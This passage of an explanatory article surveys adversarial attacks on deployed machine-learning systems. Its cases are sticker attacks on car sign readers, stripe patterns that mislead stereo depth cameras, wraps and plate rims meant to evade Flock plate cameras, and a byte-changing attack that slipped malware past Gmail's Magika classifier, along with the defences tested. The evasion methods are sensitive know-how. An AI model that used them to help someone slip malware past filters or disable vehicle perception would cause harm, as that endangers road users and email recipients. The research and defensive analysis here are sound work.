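| Poster over the whole sign, faint changes | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti words | US | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign is a gross error, since anyone can still read the word "STOP" between the stickers. The US classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was fairly low, ranging from 37% to 79% for the black and white stickers, while the German classifier often reached 99% for its wrong label.

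The experiment was much easier for the attacker than an attack on a real road would be. Eykholt and colleagues had full knowledge of both classifiers and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the US classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about 70% of the time and the German one 60%, although the answer was still wrong in at least 90% of cases. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can read it. The US classifier could only choose among 17 signs, so it could not report that a sign was damaged or unknown.

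### The first production car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign reader. They worked at Harman, a maker of car electronics, but knew nothing about the model inside the car, so they designed altered speed-limit signs on surrogate classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car's model. Their search used 32 new random views at each step, or about 96,000 over 3,000 steps. They limited the changes to shades of grey so that the marks might pass for wear or sun damage.

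The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical. So they showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45 degrees, and tested the photographs on a classifier that had not been used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose a smaller set of these to print, partly based on how visible the changes were.

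Morgulis and colleagues drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the reader reported the attacker's speed limit or if it froze for about a minute, which nobody had planned. They counted it as a failure if the reader reported nothing.

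The 40% figure applies to signs that had passed a strict selection, so a new sign would do worse. This matters little to an attacker, who can run the same selection at home and needs only one sign that works. The test also covered only one unnamed car, which is a more serious limit because later work suggests that cars differ widely.

### Thirty attempts on commercial sign readers

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

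The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. One extends the method of Eykholt and colleagues to object detectors. The other two come from the papers *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three and designed each on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions make 30 combinations.

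The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
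| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 combinations, the attack had no effect on any run. In the other two, it hid a stop sign on every run from the car that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. The same two designs failed against that car's speed-limit function. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its original paper had reported success against one unnamed commercial car.

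An average of 6.67% is therefore a poor guide to any particular car. Most functions withstood every attack, while one failed completely against attacks that had transferred less than half the time between academic models. A manufacturer must test its own product to learn which case applies.

The study used only three runs per combination, though the results never varied between runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands. They also measured what the car displayed, and a driver who looks at the road can still see a stop sign that the dashboard has missed.

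### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the spot, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops a vanished object within three seconds. These cars instead stored a sign's type and position until they had passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

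With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack, which creates a false sign, has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent moments, its chance of changing what the car displays is

x^m for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − x)^m for a false sign.

Over 20 independent moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it throughout. A false sign that the model accepts only 10% of the time at each moment has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being accepted at least once, so the much weaker attack is about seven times as likely to work.

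| Success at each moment | Moments | Hiding succeeds | False sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10% | 5 | under 0.1% | 41% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 20 | under 0.1% | 88% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues used two to five moments, because the cars needed at most a second to store a sign and a sign stays in view for at least a few seconds. Assuming that the moments are independent exaggerates the gap, because successive camera images look much alike and an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. Real attacks fall between this case and full independence.

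Success also depends on distance, so an attack with a respectable average can hardly work at some distances. Against a detector that the attacker knew completely, the *Fooling the Eyes* attack hid a stop sign in an average of 47.5% of frames over the last 30 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. After allowing for memory, the researchers put its overall success at 5.2%.

The *Seeing isn't Believing* paper proposed a hiding attack, which conceals a real sign, and an appearing attack, which creates a false one. Measured frame by frame, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often. When the measurement accounted for the system's memory, the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack.

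Memory cannot explain all the failures on the road. The one car that stored nothing withstood all six attacks against it, and the car whose stop-sign function failed did store stop signs. The high figures for false signs were also calculated for academic models, since the researchers tested the cars only with attacks that hide real signs. Still, it follows from the design that adding memory so that cars miss fewer real signs also makes a single false detection last longer.

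### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In a self-driving car, several stages separate the detector from the brakes. A tracker starts following a sign after a few consecutive detections and drops it after a run of misses. A planner then decides where to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both whether attacks fooled the detector (component-level success) and whether they made the car run the stop sign (system-level success). Their work came from the same laboratory as the study of commercial cars.

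Researchers printed stop signs altered by five adversarial attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often each detector found them in each distance range. They then ran a driving simulator that deleted detections at the measured miss rates. Against the detectors alone, the attacks had success rates from 5.2% to 71.2%. In ten simulated approaches at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign.

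The attacks worked at the wrong distances to prevent the car from stopping in time. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack must keep the tracker from holding the sign when the car is that far away. One of the attacks hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. If the tracker drops a sign after six consecutive misses, and misses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

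The highest component-level score, 71.2%, was also inflated. It came from Eykholt and colleagues' method against an older detector, YOLO v2, and was averaged over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest ranges, the detector never found even an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, which is too late to stop at these speeds.

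Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. They optimised only for distances between the point where the detector normally first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes in the search, since earlier attacks had treated all sizes alike. A sign's size in the picture, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at steady speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so a 40-pixel sign gets four times the weight of an 80-pixel one.

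| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs past the stop line, original | Runs past the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

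The component-level scores rose much less. Against YOLO v5, the attack's score rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph went from none to all. A component-level score is therefore of little use without the distances at which the attack worked and the distance at which the car has to act.

The rest of the car also affects whether an attack succeeds. When the researchers varied the tracker's settings and braking strength at 35 mph, even the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in about 18% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 98%. A car that brakes gently has to start braking earlier, when the sign still looks small and is easy to hide.

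The results for stop signs do not hold for every object. In the same simulator, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign, and in 82% afterwards. Car wraps apply the same idea to whole vehicles.

These results come from simulation, so they are less certain than the tests on real cars. The simulated car also lacked the lasting memory that Wang, Xie and colleagues later found, which could have made it keep obeying a sign it had detected only briefly.

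### Stripes in front of a stereo camera

A depth camera produces a distance instead of a label. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, as a pair of eyes does. Software looks for the same detail in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If the shift is d pixels, the lenses are B metres apart and the focal length is f pixels, the distance is

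Z = f · B / d.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12, a shift of 12 pixels means an object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every four pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the neighbouring stripes at 8 and 16 pixels almost as well as its true match at 12. Those false matches would put the object at 15 metres and 7.5 metres respectively.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) reports that an attacker can control which wrong distance a stereo camera measures. It traces the weakness to how the cameras sample a scene into pixels and to the calibration that prepares the two pictures for matching. When several stripes match almost equally well, small distortions from these steps can determine which one the camera uses. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther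 away or 12 metres closer than they were.

The attack needs no gradients and no surrogate model. It also worked on BM and SGBM, two conventional matching algorithms that follow fixed rules and contain no trained network. The theories of fragile features and shared neurons therefore cannot explain their errors, and adversarial training is not possible. Three deep learning models had a similar weakness, as did a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

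Researchers already knew that stereo matching is easy to mislead. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how two bright lights can appear as a single nearby obstacle, because the software pairs similar-looking features without understanding the scene. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that most earlier attacks on stereo systems were digital and assumed full knowledge of the model. Repeating stripes are far simpler and already exist on roads. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives fences as an example and quotes project leader Sara Rampazzi: "These things can also happen naturally".

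People make some mistakes about depth too. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that flat pictures that look three-dimensional to people also fool depth models that use one camera, two cameras or several views. But a driver has other clues to distance, such as the familiar size of a car, and is unlikely to think that a striped patch on its boot lid is several metres behind it.

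According to the University of Florida, the researchers also tested the stereo attack in real-world driving. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. Half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

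With a false obstacle, as with a false sign, the attacker needs only a brief error, because an emergency braking system has to act quickly on little evidence. The sudden stop endangers whoever is driving behind. An error that makes a real obstacle seem farther away would presumably have to last longer to cause a crash, since the car could still brake once it measured the distance correctly again.

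Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores that the matching step already produces. Several near-equal scores are a sign of a repeating pattern, and the software can then suppress the doubtful distance. This deals with the ambiguity whether an attacker causes it or an ordinary repeating object does, such as a fence.

### When other stages fail to stop the error

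Trackers and second sensors protect a car only if they can override a wrong output. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small research vehicles that had neither. The vehicles moved at walking speed, and a single network used each camera frame to compute a point to steer towards. Fake lane lines from a projector shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale, and a version of PGD shifted it by 0.42.

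The PGD figure is less meaningful than it seems. The attacker already needed access to the vehicle's software, and overwriting the steering command from there had a larger effect, 0.72, with almost no computation. PGD was so slow on the vehicle's computer that it cut the frame rate by 68.5%. It also had a very large limit on how far it could change each value. It started from a random point within that limit, and its ten steps together could move each value by only a tenth of the limit, so much of the disturbance may have come from random noise. The projected lines are the more realistic threat, although a person would see them too and might also mistake them for real ones.

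Not all full-size cars have other sensors that could help. Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor. He adds that neither kind of car reliably recognises unusual situations.

Adding more sensors does not guarantee protection. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to attack two systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They disturbed only the camera images, using blur, coloured interference stripes or small perturbations that add ghost objects. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, so a car that finishes half the route and hits one other vehicle scores 50 × 0.6 = 30. In the worst case, the attacks cut the score by 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames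 was enough to cause severe failures. The undisturbed sensors did not prevent either system from failing, probably because each had learned to depend on its cameras and had no separate check that could overrule them. The tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, and two of the three attacks were closer to jamming the camera than to a calculated perturbation.

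## Car wraps and number-plate cameras

Many drivers would like to stay out of the records of number-plate cameras, whereas few people have a reason to make a stranger's car miss a stop sign. According to *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026), the company Flock Safety has at least 135,000 cameras in the United States, and police can search data from cameras outside their own area. The ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, cites Flock's own figure of more than 20 billion plate scans a month.

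A typical plate reader finds a plate in the picture, reads the characters and compares them with police lists, such as those of stolen cars. Flock's cameras also record the rest of the car. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes a company page that lists make, colour and body type. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation that adds decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. Flock calls the result a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which police can search without a full plate number. Even with the plate hidden, a driver who wants to leave no record therefore has to stop the software from detecting a vehicle at all, which is a hiding attack.

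### How a threshold removes a record

A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the software discards any object that scores below a chosen threshold. The software needs some threshold because detectors also give low scores to shadows, bins and hedges.

If the threshold is 75% and an ordinary car scores 90%, a pattern must lower the score below 75% to keep the car out of the records. At 74%, the detector still rates the object as probably a car, and the attacker doesn't need to make it produce a different label. The operator could lower the threshold to 60% so that the car is recorded again, but this would also produce more false records.

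A passing car also appears in many frames, and a single frame that scores above the threshold may be enough to trigger the camera. The pattern therefore has to work in every frame, just as an attacker must keep a stop sign hidden the whole time from a car that stores the signs it detects.

### From eyeglass frames to clothing

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that stopped a face recognition network from identifying the wearer or made it identify the wearer as someone else. Like the later stickers for stop signs, the frames had to work across varying views and use colours that a printer can produce.

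Eyeglass frames change whose face the software reports, but a person detector can still find the wearer. In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium attacked person detection with a colourful patch that people could print and hang around their necks (World Economic Forum, 2019). A later T-shirt hid its wearer from one detector in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for the best earlier pattern. However, a camera that needs only one good frame would still detect the wearer almost every time.

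Results on digital images do not reliably predict results on live cameras. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested physical disguises against live face recognition and concluded that digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of a live system.

### The noRecognition tests

Bill Swearingen, who founded the security company SIXCYBER, spent about a year developing noRecognition, a program that generates patterns and improves them by testing them on detection software. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claim that, after about 31 million tests, the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He says the detectors include software used in systems associated with Flock.

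The claim is narrower than it sounds. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes the tests as digital and quotes Swearingen as still searching for "that one pattern that works across many models at once", so he has probably found a separate pattern for each detector. An open-source detector is also only a surrogate for a commercial camera, which may use different settings and additional checks. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that Swearingen has published little about how the patterns work.

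The first public test on a real camera took place in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris and drove it past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops cautioned in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* that this was a single test.

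The following month, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* described Donut Media's own account of its testing, which was less flattering.

| Condition of the Yaris | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected as a vehicle with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern over the body | Still detected, at some moments with no apparent effect |
| Pattern over the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

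The score for the unwrapped car came from the camera, and the testers could see whether the camera triggered. The 75% threshold, however, comes from Swearingen. The explanation for the final result depends on that figure, but the result itself does not. Neither Carscoops's account of the test nor Cluley's earlier report includes a comment from Flock, which knows its own threshold and could easily confirm or correct the figure.

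The test also does not show whether the pattern mattered. Covering the windows removes one of the most recognisable features of a car, so plain grey vinyl over the same area might have worked just as well. Carscoops mentions no such comparison and does not give the number of repeated passes. In August, Swearingen said that the wheels had been a challenge, but Cluley does not mention the windows. If the windows were already covered at DEF CON, there is less reason to credit the pattern on the bodywork for that result too.

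The two accounts also differ on what the camera keeps. In August, the car reportedly still appeared in the footage, but Swearingen later said that the camera saves no photograph below the threshold. The difference matters for privacy because police could search any stored footage again with a better detector.

### A measured test of a wrapped car

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, provide some of the measurements that the Yaris test lacks. They photographed a Peugeot 307 from many angles before and after covering it in a pattern designed using an older detector, YOLO v3. They then ran six public detectors on the photographs, with a threshold of 25%.

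| Detector | Missed, unwrapped car | Missed, wrapped car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLO v8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |

The wrap clearly worked against YOLO v5, though that detector still found the car in 83% of cases. The smaller differences mean little, because two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the unwrapped one, and the researchers took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, in different light. For the three detectors they also tested in simulation, the pattern raised the miss rate by 31 to 50 percentage points in simulation but by only 2.5 to 13 points on the real car. In fading evening light, YOLO v5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time, probably because the camera could no longer capture the pattern's fine detail.

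Detectors often recognised the Peugeot by its windows, wheels and headlights, which fits the result for the Yaris. Their errors were much stranger in pictures taken from a drone, where the wheels are out of view. Various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle, but Di and colleagues took only 26 of these pictures.

In one photograph, the wrap lowered a detector's confidence from 90% to 74%. This still counted as a detection because the threshold was 25%, but with a threshold of 75% the photograph would have produced no record. Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable, so this does not predict how a Flock camera would respond. However, it shows that a wrap's success rate depends heavily on the threshold, which the operator can change at any time.

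These misses are all gross errors, because anyone at the roadside would see a car. The wrap makes the car more conspicuous to people, and Carscoops remarks that the Yaris would be easy to pick out from a million others. A police officer with a description of it would not need a database to identify it. Covered side windows also make the driver a danger to other people.

### Patterns on and around the plate

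A pattern on the number plate can be far less obvious. The journalist Benn Jordan demonstrated a clear sticker that, according to Carscoops, disrupts plate-reading software but leaves the plate readable to people. Carscoops gives no success rate.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, measured a related attack. They mounted a printed rim around a plate without covering any of it, and photographed the car from different distances and angles and in different light. The rim reduced the number of correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60.0% in full sunlight, but increased it by 35% at night with a camera flash. The researchers think the rim helped the software find the plate, which the flash had already made easy to read.

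The white-box attack targeted a single open-source plate reader and was designed for one car and one plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy deliberately did not test it on commercial systems, so its effect on a Flock camera is unknown. The attack cost less than $100, and AI coding assistants wrote all of the software. An attacker might therefore need little money or expertise if the model inside a commercial reader leaked.

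Even a rim that halved how often a commercial camera read the plate would give a regular driver little privacy. Suppose each camera would otherwise always read the plate, and the rim defeats each one independently half the time. A driver who passes five cameras would escape all of them on only 3% of trips. Someone who needs to get past one camera once, such as a thief leaving a shop, would have a 50% chance of success.

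A second version of the rim aimed to make the plate reader report a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters, and it succeeded in 13.8% of photographs. This attack may do more harm than a failed reading, because the false number may belong to somebody else. Jalopnik reports that police detained the journalist Joel Feder after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen, and cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms. An attacker who can choose the wrong number could deliberately cause a stop like Feder's.

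### Florida's law on obscured plates

Florida increased the penalties for obscuring a plate on October 1, 2025, when House Bill 253 took effect. The offence had previously carried only a fine (Marsey, 2025, *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*). It became a second-degree misdemeanour, although the rule itself hardly changed. The maximum penalty is 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to The Space Coast Rocket, a local newspaper. The bill also created a separate offence of possessing a "license plate obscuring device", with heavier penalties for selling one or using one to commit a crime.

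The bill's sponsor was mainly concerned with devices that hide or swap plates, and people also call it the "tag flipping" law (Bankson, 2026, *Legislature fixes license plate obscuring law*). But its wording is much broader, banning devices that interfere with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" of a plate's main features, or with the ability to record them (Jacksonville Today, 2025). "Legibility" could refer to human readers alone, but "detectability" and recording seem to include cameras.

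In December 2025 Carscoops argued that this language covers Jordan's sticker, even if people can easily read the plate. That reading is plausible, and the language could also cover the printed rim, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy consider legal in Texas because it hides no part of the plate.

The law first caused trouble for drivers with ordinary plate frames. News4JAX's *Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges* (2026) describes a driver who received a criminal citation for a frame that the car dealer had supplied. The driver's law firm sued to stop enforcement of the law. The state's motor vehicle department had already told police that frames were legal if they left the plate number and registration sticker visible. Legislators then revised the rules on frames, and WFTV's *These new Florida laws are now in effect* (2026) reports that the change took effect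 on October 1, 2026. Cluley regards it as an open question whether lawmakers will ban wraps that leave the plate uncovered.

### Privacy and policing

The privacy objection to plate cameras is that they record everyone, not only suspects, and drivers cannot opt out. In OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project points out that the records show when people go to work, visit a doctor or take a child to daycare. Police can look up these movements long afterwards. Jalopnik mentions officers who abused the system to stalk their wives. Swearingen says he began his project partly because cameras tracking people at a protest made him uneasy. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) objects that Florida's law protects the cameras'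 view of every car.

Police leaders reply that the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people. OPB also cites a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras deter car theft. A pattern that hid a protester's car from the cameras would hide a kidnapper's car equally well.

The privacy objection is a much better argument for limiting what police may store and search than for using adversarial patterns. The patterns tested so far are either conspicuous or unreliable. A pattern that works only some of the time helps a criminal who must evade one camera more than a commuter who passes the same cameras every day. Limits on the records would also protect people who cannot afford to wrap a car. The ACLU of South Dakota recommends working with local police and elected officials to keep local cameras out of a national surveillance system.

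People who trust a pattern may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train on them, but a maker could collect examples from the street once people use them. The maker can then update its software, and customers may not know that their old wrap or T-shirt has stopped working. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) similarly warned that unrepresentative tests can cause harm, including discrimination and prosecution. Advocates had approached several of its authors about using adversarial attacks in high-risk situations.

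## Gmail's malware filter

Gmail scans attachments for malicious software (malware) before delivering them. The scanner uses Magika, a neural network from Google that identifies a file's type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a few bytes of a file makes Magika misidentify it, which can let malware through the whole system. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

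### Three stages

A thorough scan is slow and expensive, so Gmail cannot run every scanner on every attachment. Instead, detection has three stages.

1. A fast check looks for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware.
2. If it finds none, Magika and some older tools identify the file's type and choose a specialised scanner.
3. That scanner looks for one kind of malware, such as malicious PDFs or Windows programs.

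Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. It gives every file type a probability and returns the most likely one, or a generic label such as "unknown" if no type is probable enough. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 1.2 million files of 113 types. It scored 99% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a type's files that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that type. Older tools follow handwritten rules and can be fragile too. One recognises a certain line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign.

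According to the blog post announcing its release (*Magika*, 2024), Google's Magika model handles hundreds of billions of files a week for Gmail and other Google services. It also lets Google send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

Gmail uses a file's type to choose a malware scanner, so mistaking a PDF for a Windows program sends it to a scanner that looks for malicious Windows code instead of the PDF scanner. Malware in the PDF can then get through even when both scanners work as designed. On a desktop computer, the same mistake might only produce the wrong icon.

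Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the Windows scanner catches 5% of them. If an attack misroutes 90% of these PDFs to the Windows scanner, the whole system catches only 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 14%. Misrouting the files is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

### Searching over bytes

Google had published the same model that it ran in Gmail, so Nasr and colleagues could make a white-box attack. But they could not move every value a little way along the gradient, as attacks on images do. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255 and often stands for a symbol, not an amount. In text, 65 stands for "A" and 66 for "B", so adding 1 to a byte can change it to a different letter. Many bytes also have to keep their exact values or the file will not open.

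The researchers therefore measured an attack by how many bytes it changed (the ℓ0 measure), not by how much each byte's value changed. Testing every one-byte change is feasible because there are 391,680 of them (1,536 positions with 255 alternative values each), but there are about 77 billion two-byte changes.

The gradient makes the search manageable by narrowing down which changes to test. Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to attack language models. The method uses the gradient to shortlist changes, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats.

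Testing the candidates matters because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a byte can be a large change. For example, the gradient might predict that three replacements will raise the model's loss by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, when they actually raise it by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. An attacker who trusted the predictions would choose the first replacement, which raises the loss the least.

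The altered file also has to keep working. Most formats have room for comments, names or other details that do not affect what the file does, so the researchers changed only those parts.

### What the attack achieved

When Nasr and colleagues did not require files to keep working, they fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing five bytes. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, and required every file to remain valid. Reaching 90% success then took 13 bytes, still less than 1% of what Magika reads. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

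These results are for individual components rather than the whole filter. The test files came from Magika's own test data, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded files from the scanning service VirusTotal if at least one antivirus engine flagged them as malicious. The exclusion hardly affects the result for Magika, which identifies a file's type rather than whether it is malicious. But it means that the 90% is not the share of malware that would reach an inbox.

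The researchers report only one demonstration of the attack succeeding against the whole system. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns. After they made further changes to fool the older file-type tools, Gmail delivered the PDF to a second account they controlled.

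The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but recipients on other systems might have had to restore the extension first. The demonstration showed that malware could get through Gmail this way, but the success rate in real use would probably have been well below 90%.

### A defence with a secret key

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They did not try to make it immune. They planned for Gmail to use a private model that differed from the public one, so attackers would have to rely on transfer attacks.

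Retraining the model from a different random start cut the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained more surrogate models and fooled them all at once could recover most of the loss. The same approach weakened defences that changed the network's design or the parts of the file it read. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

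The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It applies one step, called a round, of the encryption standard AES to each of the 96 16-byte blocks in Magika's input. Because the key stays the same, identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks, so a network trained on scrambled files can still learn the patterns that distinguish a PDF from a ZIP. An attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a file will change the network's input.

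Full AES encryption uses many rounds, which would make the model useless. In a standard round, changing one byte alters four bytes of the scrambled block, and after two rounds it alters all 16. Two nearly identical files would then give the network inputs that appear unrelated. Nasr and colleagues found that one round had little effect on accuracy, while further rounds reduced it sharply. The single round adds less than a microsecond per file.

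The design follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since everything except the key can be public. To test it, the researchers gave the attacker 512 surrogate models trained with other keys. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

Scrambling explains only part of the fall from 90% to 20%, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second had only surrogates. Better evidence for the defence is that it withstood attacks using hundreds of surrogates, while the simpler defences failed.

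However, an attacker can often alter far more than 50 bytes. Many formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes near the start of the file, and the researchers found that enough random changes could fool even the defended model. An attacker who stole the key or sent very many test files might also get past it. Even a 20% success rate could be worthwhile for someone who sends malware to thousands of people.

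### Why human perception does not matter here

Nasr and colleagues point out that people do not judge whether a file is malicious the way they judge what a photograph shows. A program that steals passwords is malicious whether or not anyone can see that it has changed, and altering 1,000 bytes is not necessarily more noticeable than altering 10. A web page looks the same however much someone rewrites the hidden comments in its code.

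The correct file type depends on which application can open the file, so it isn't a matter of human judgement either. Some files, known as polyglots, are valid in several formats at once and so have more than one correct type.

The idea of a gross error is not very useful for files. People do not normally classify files by reading raw bytes, so there is no human error rate to compare with Magika's.

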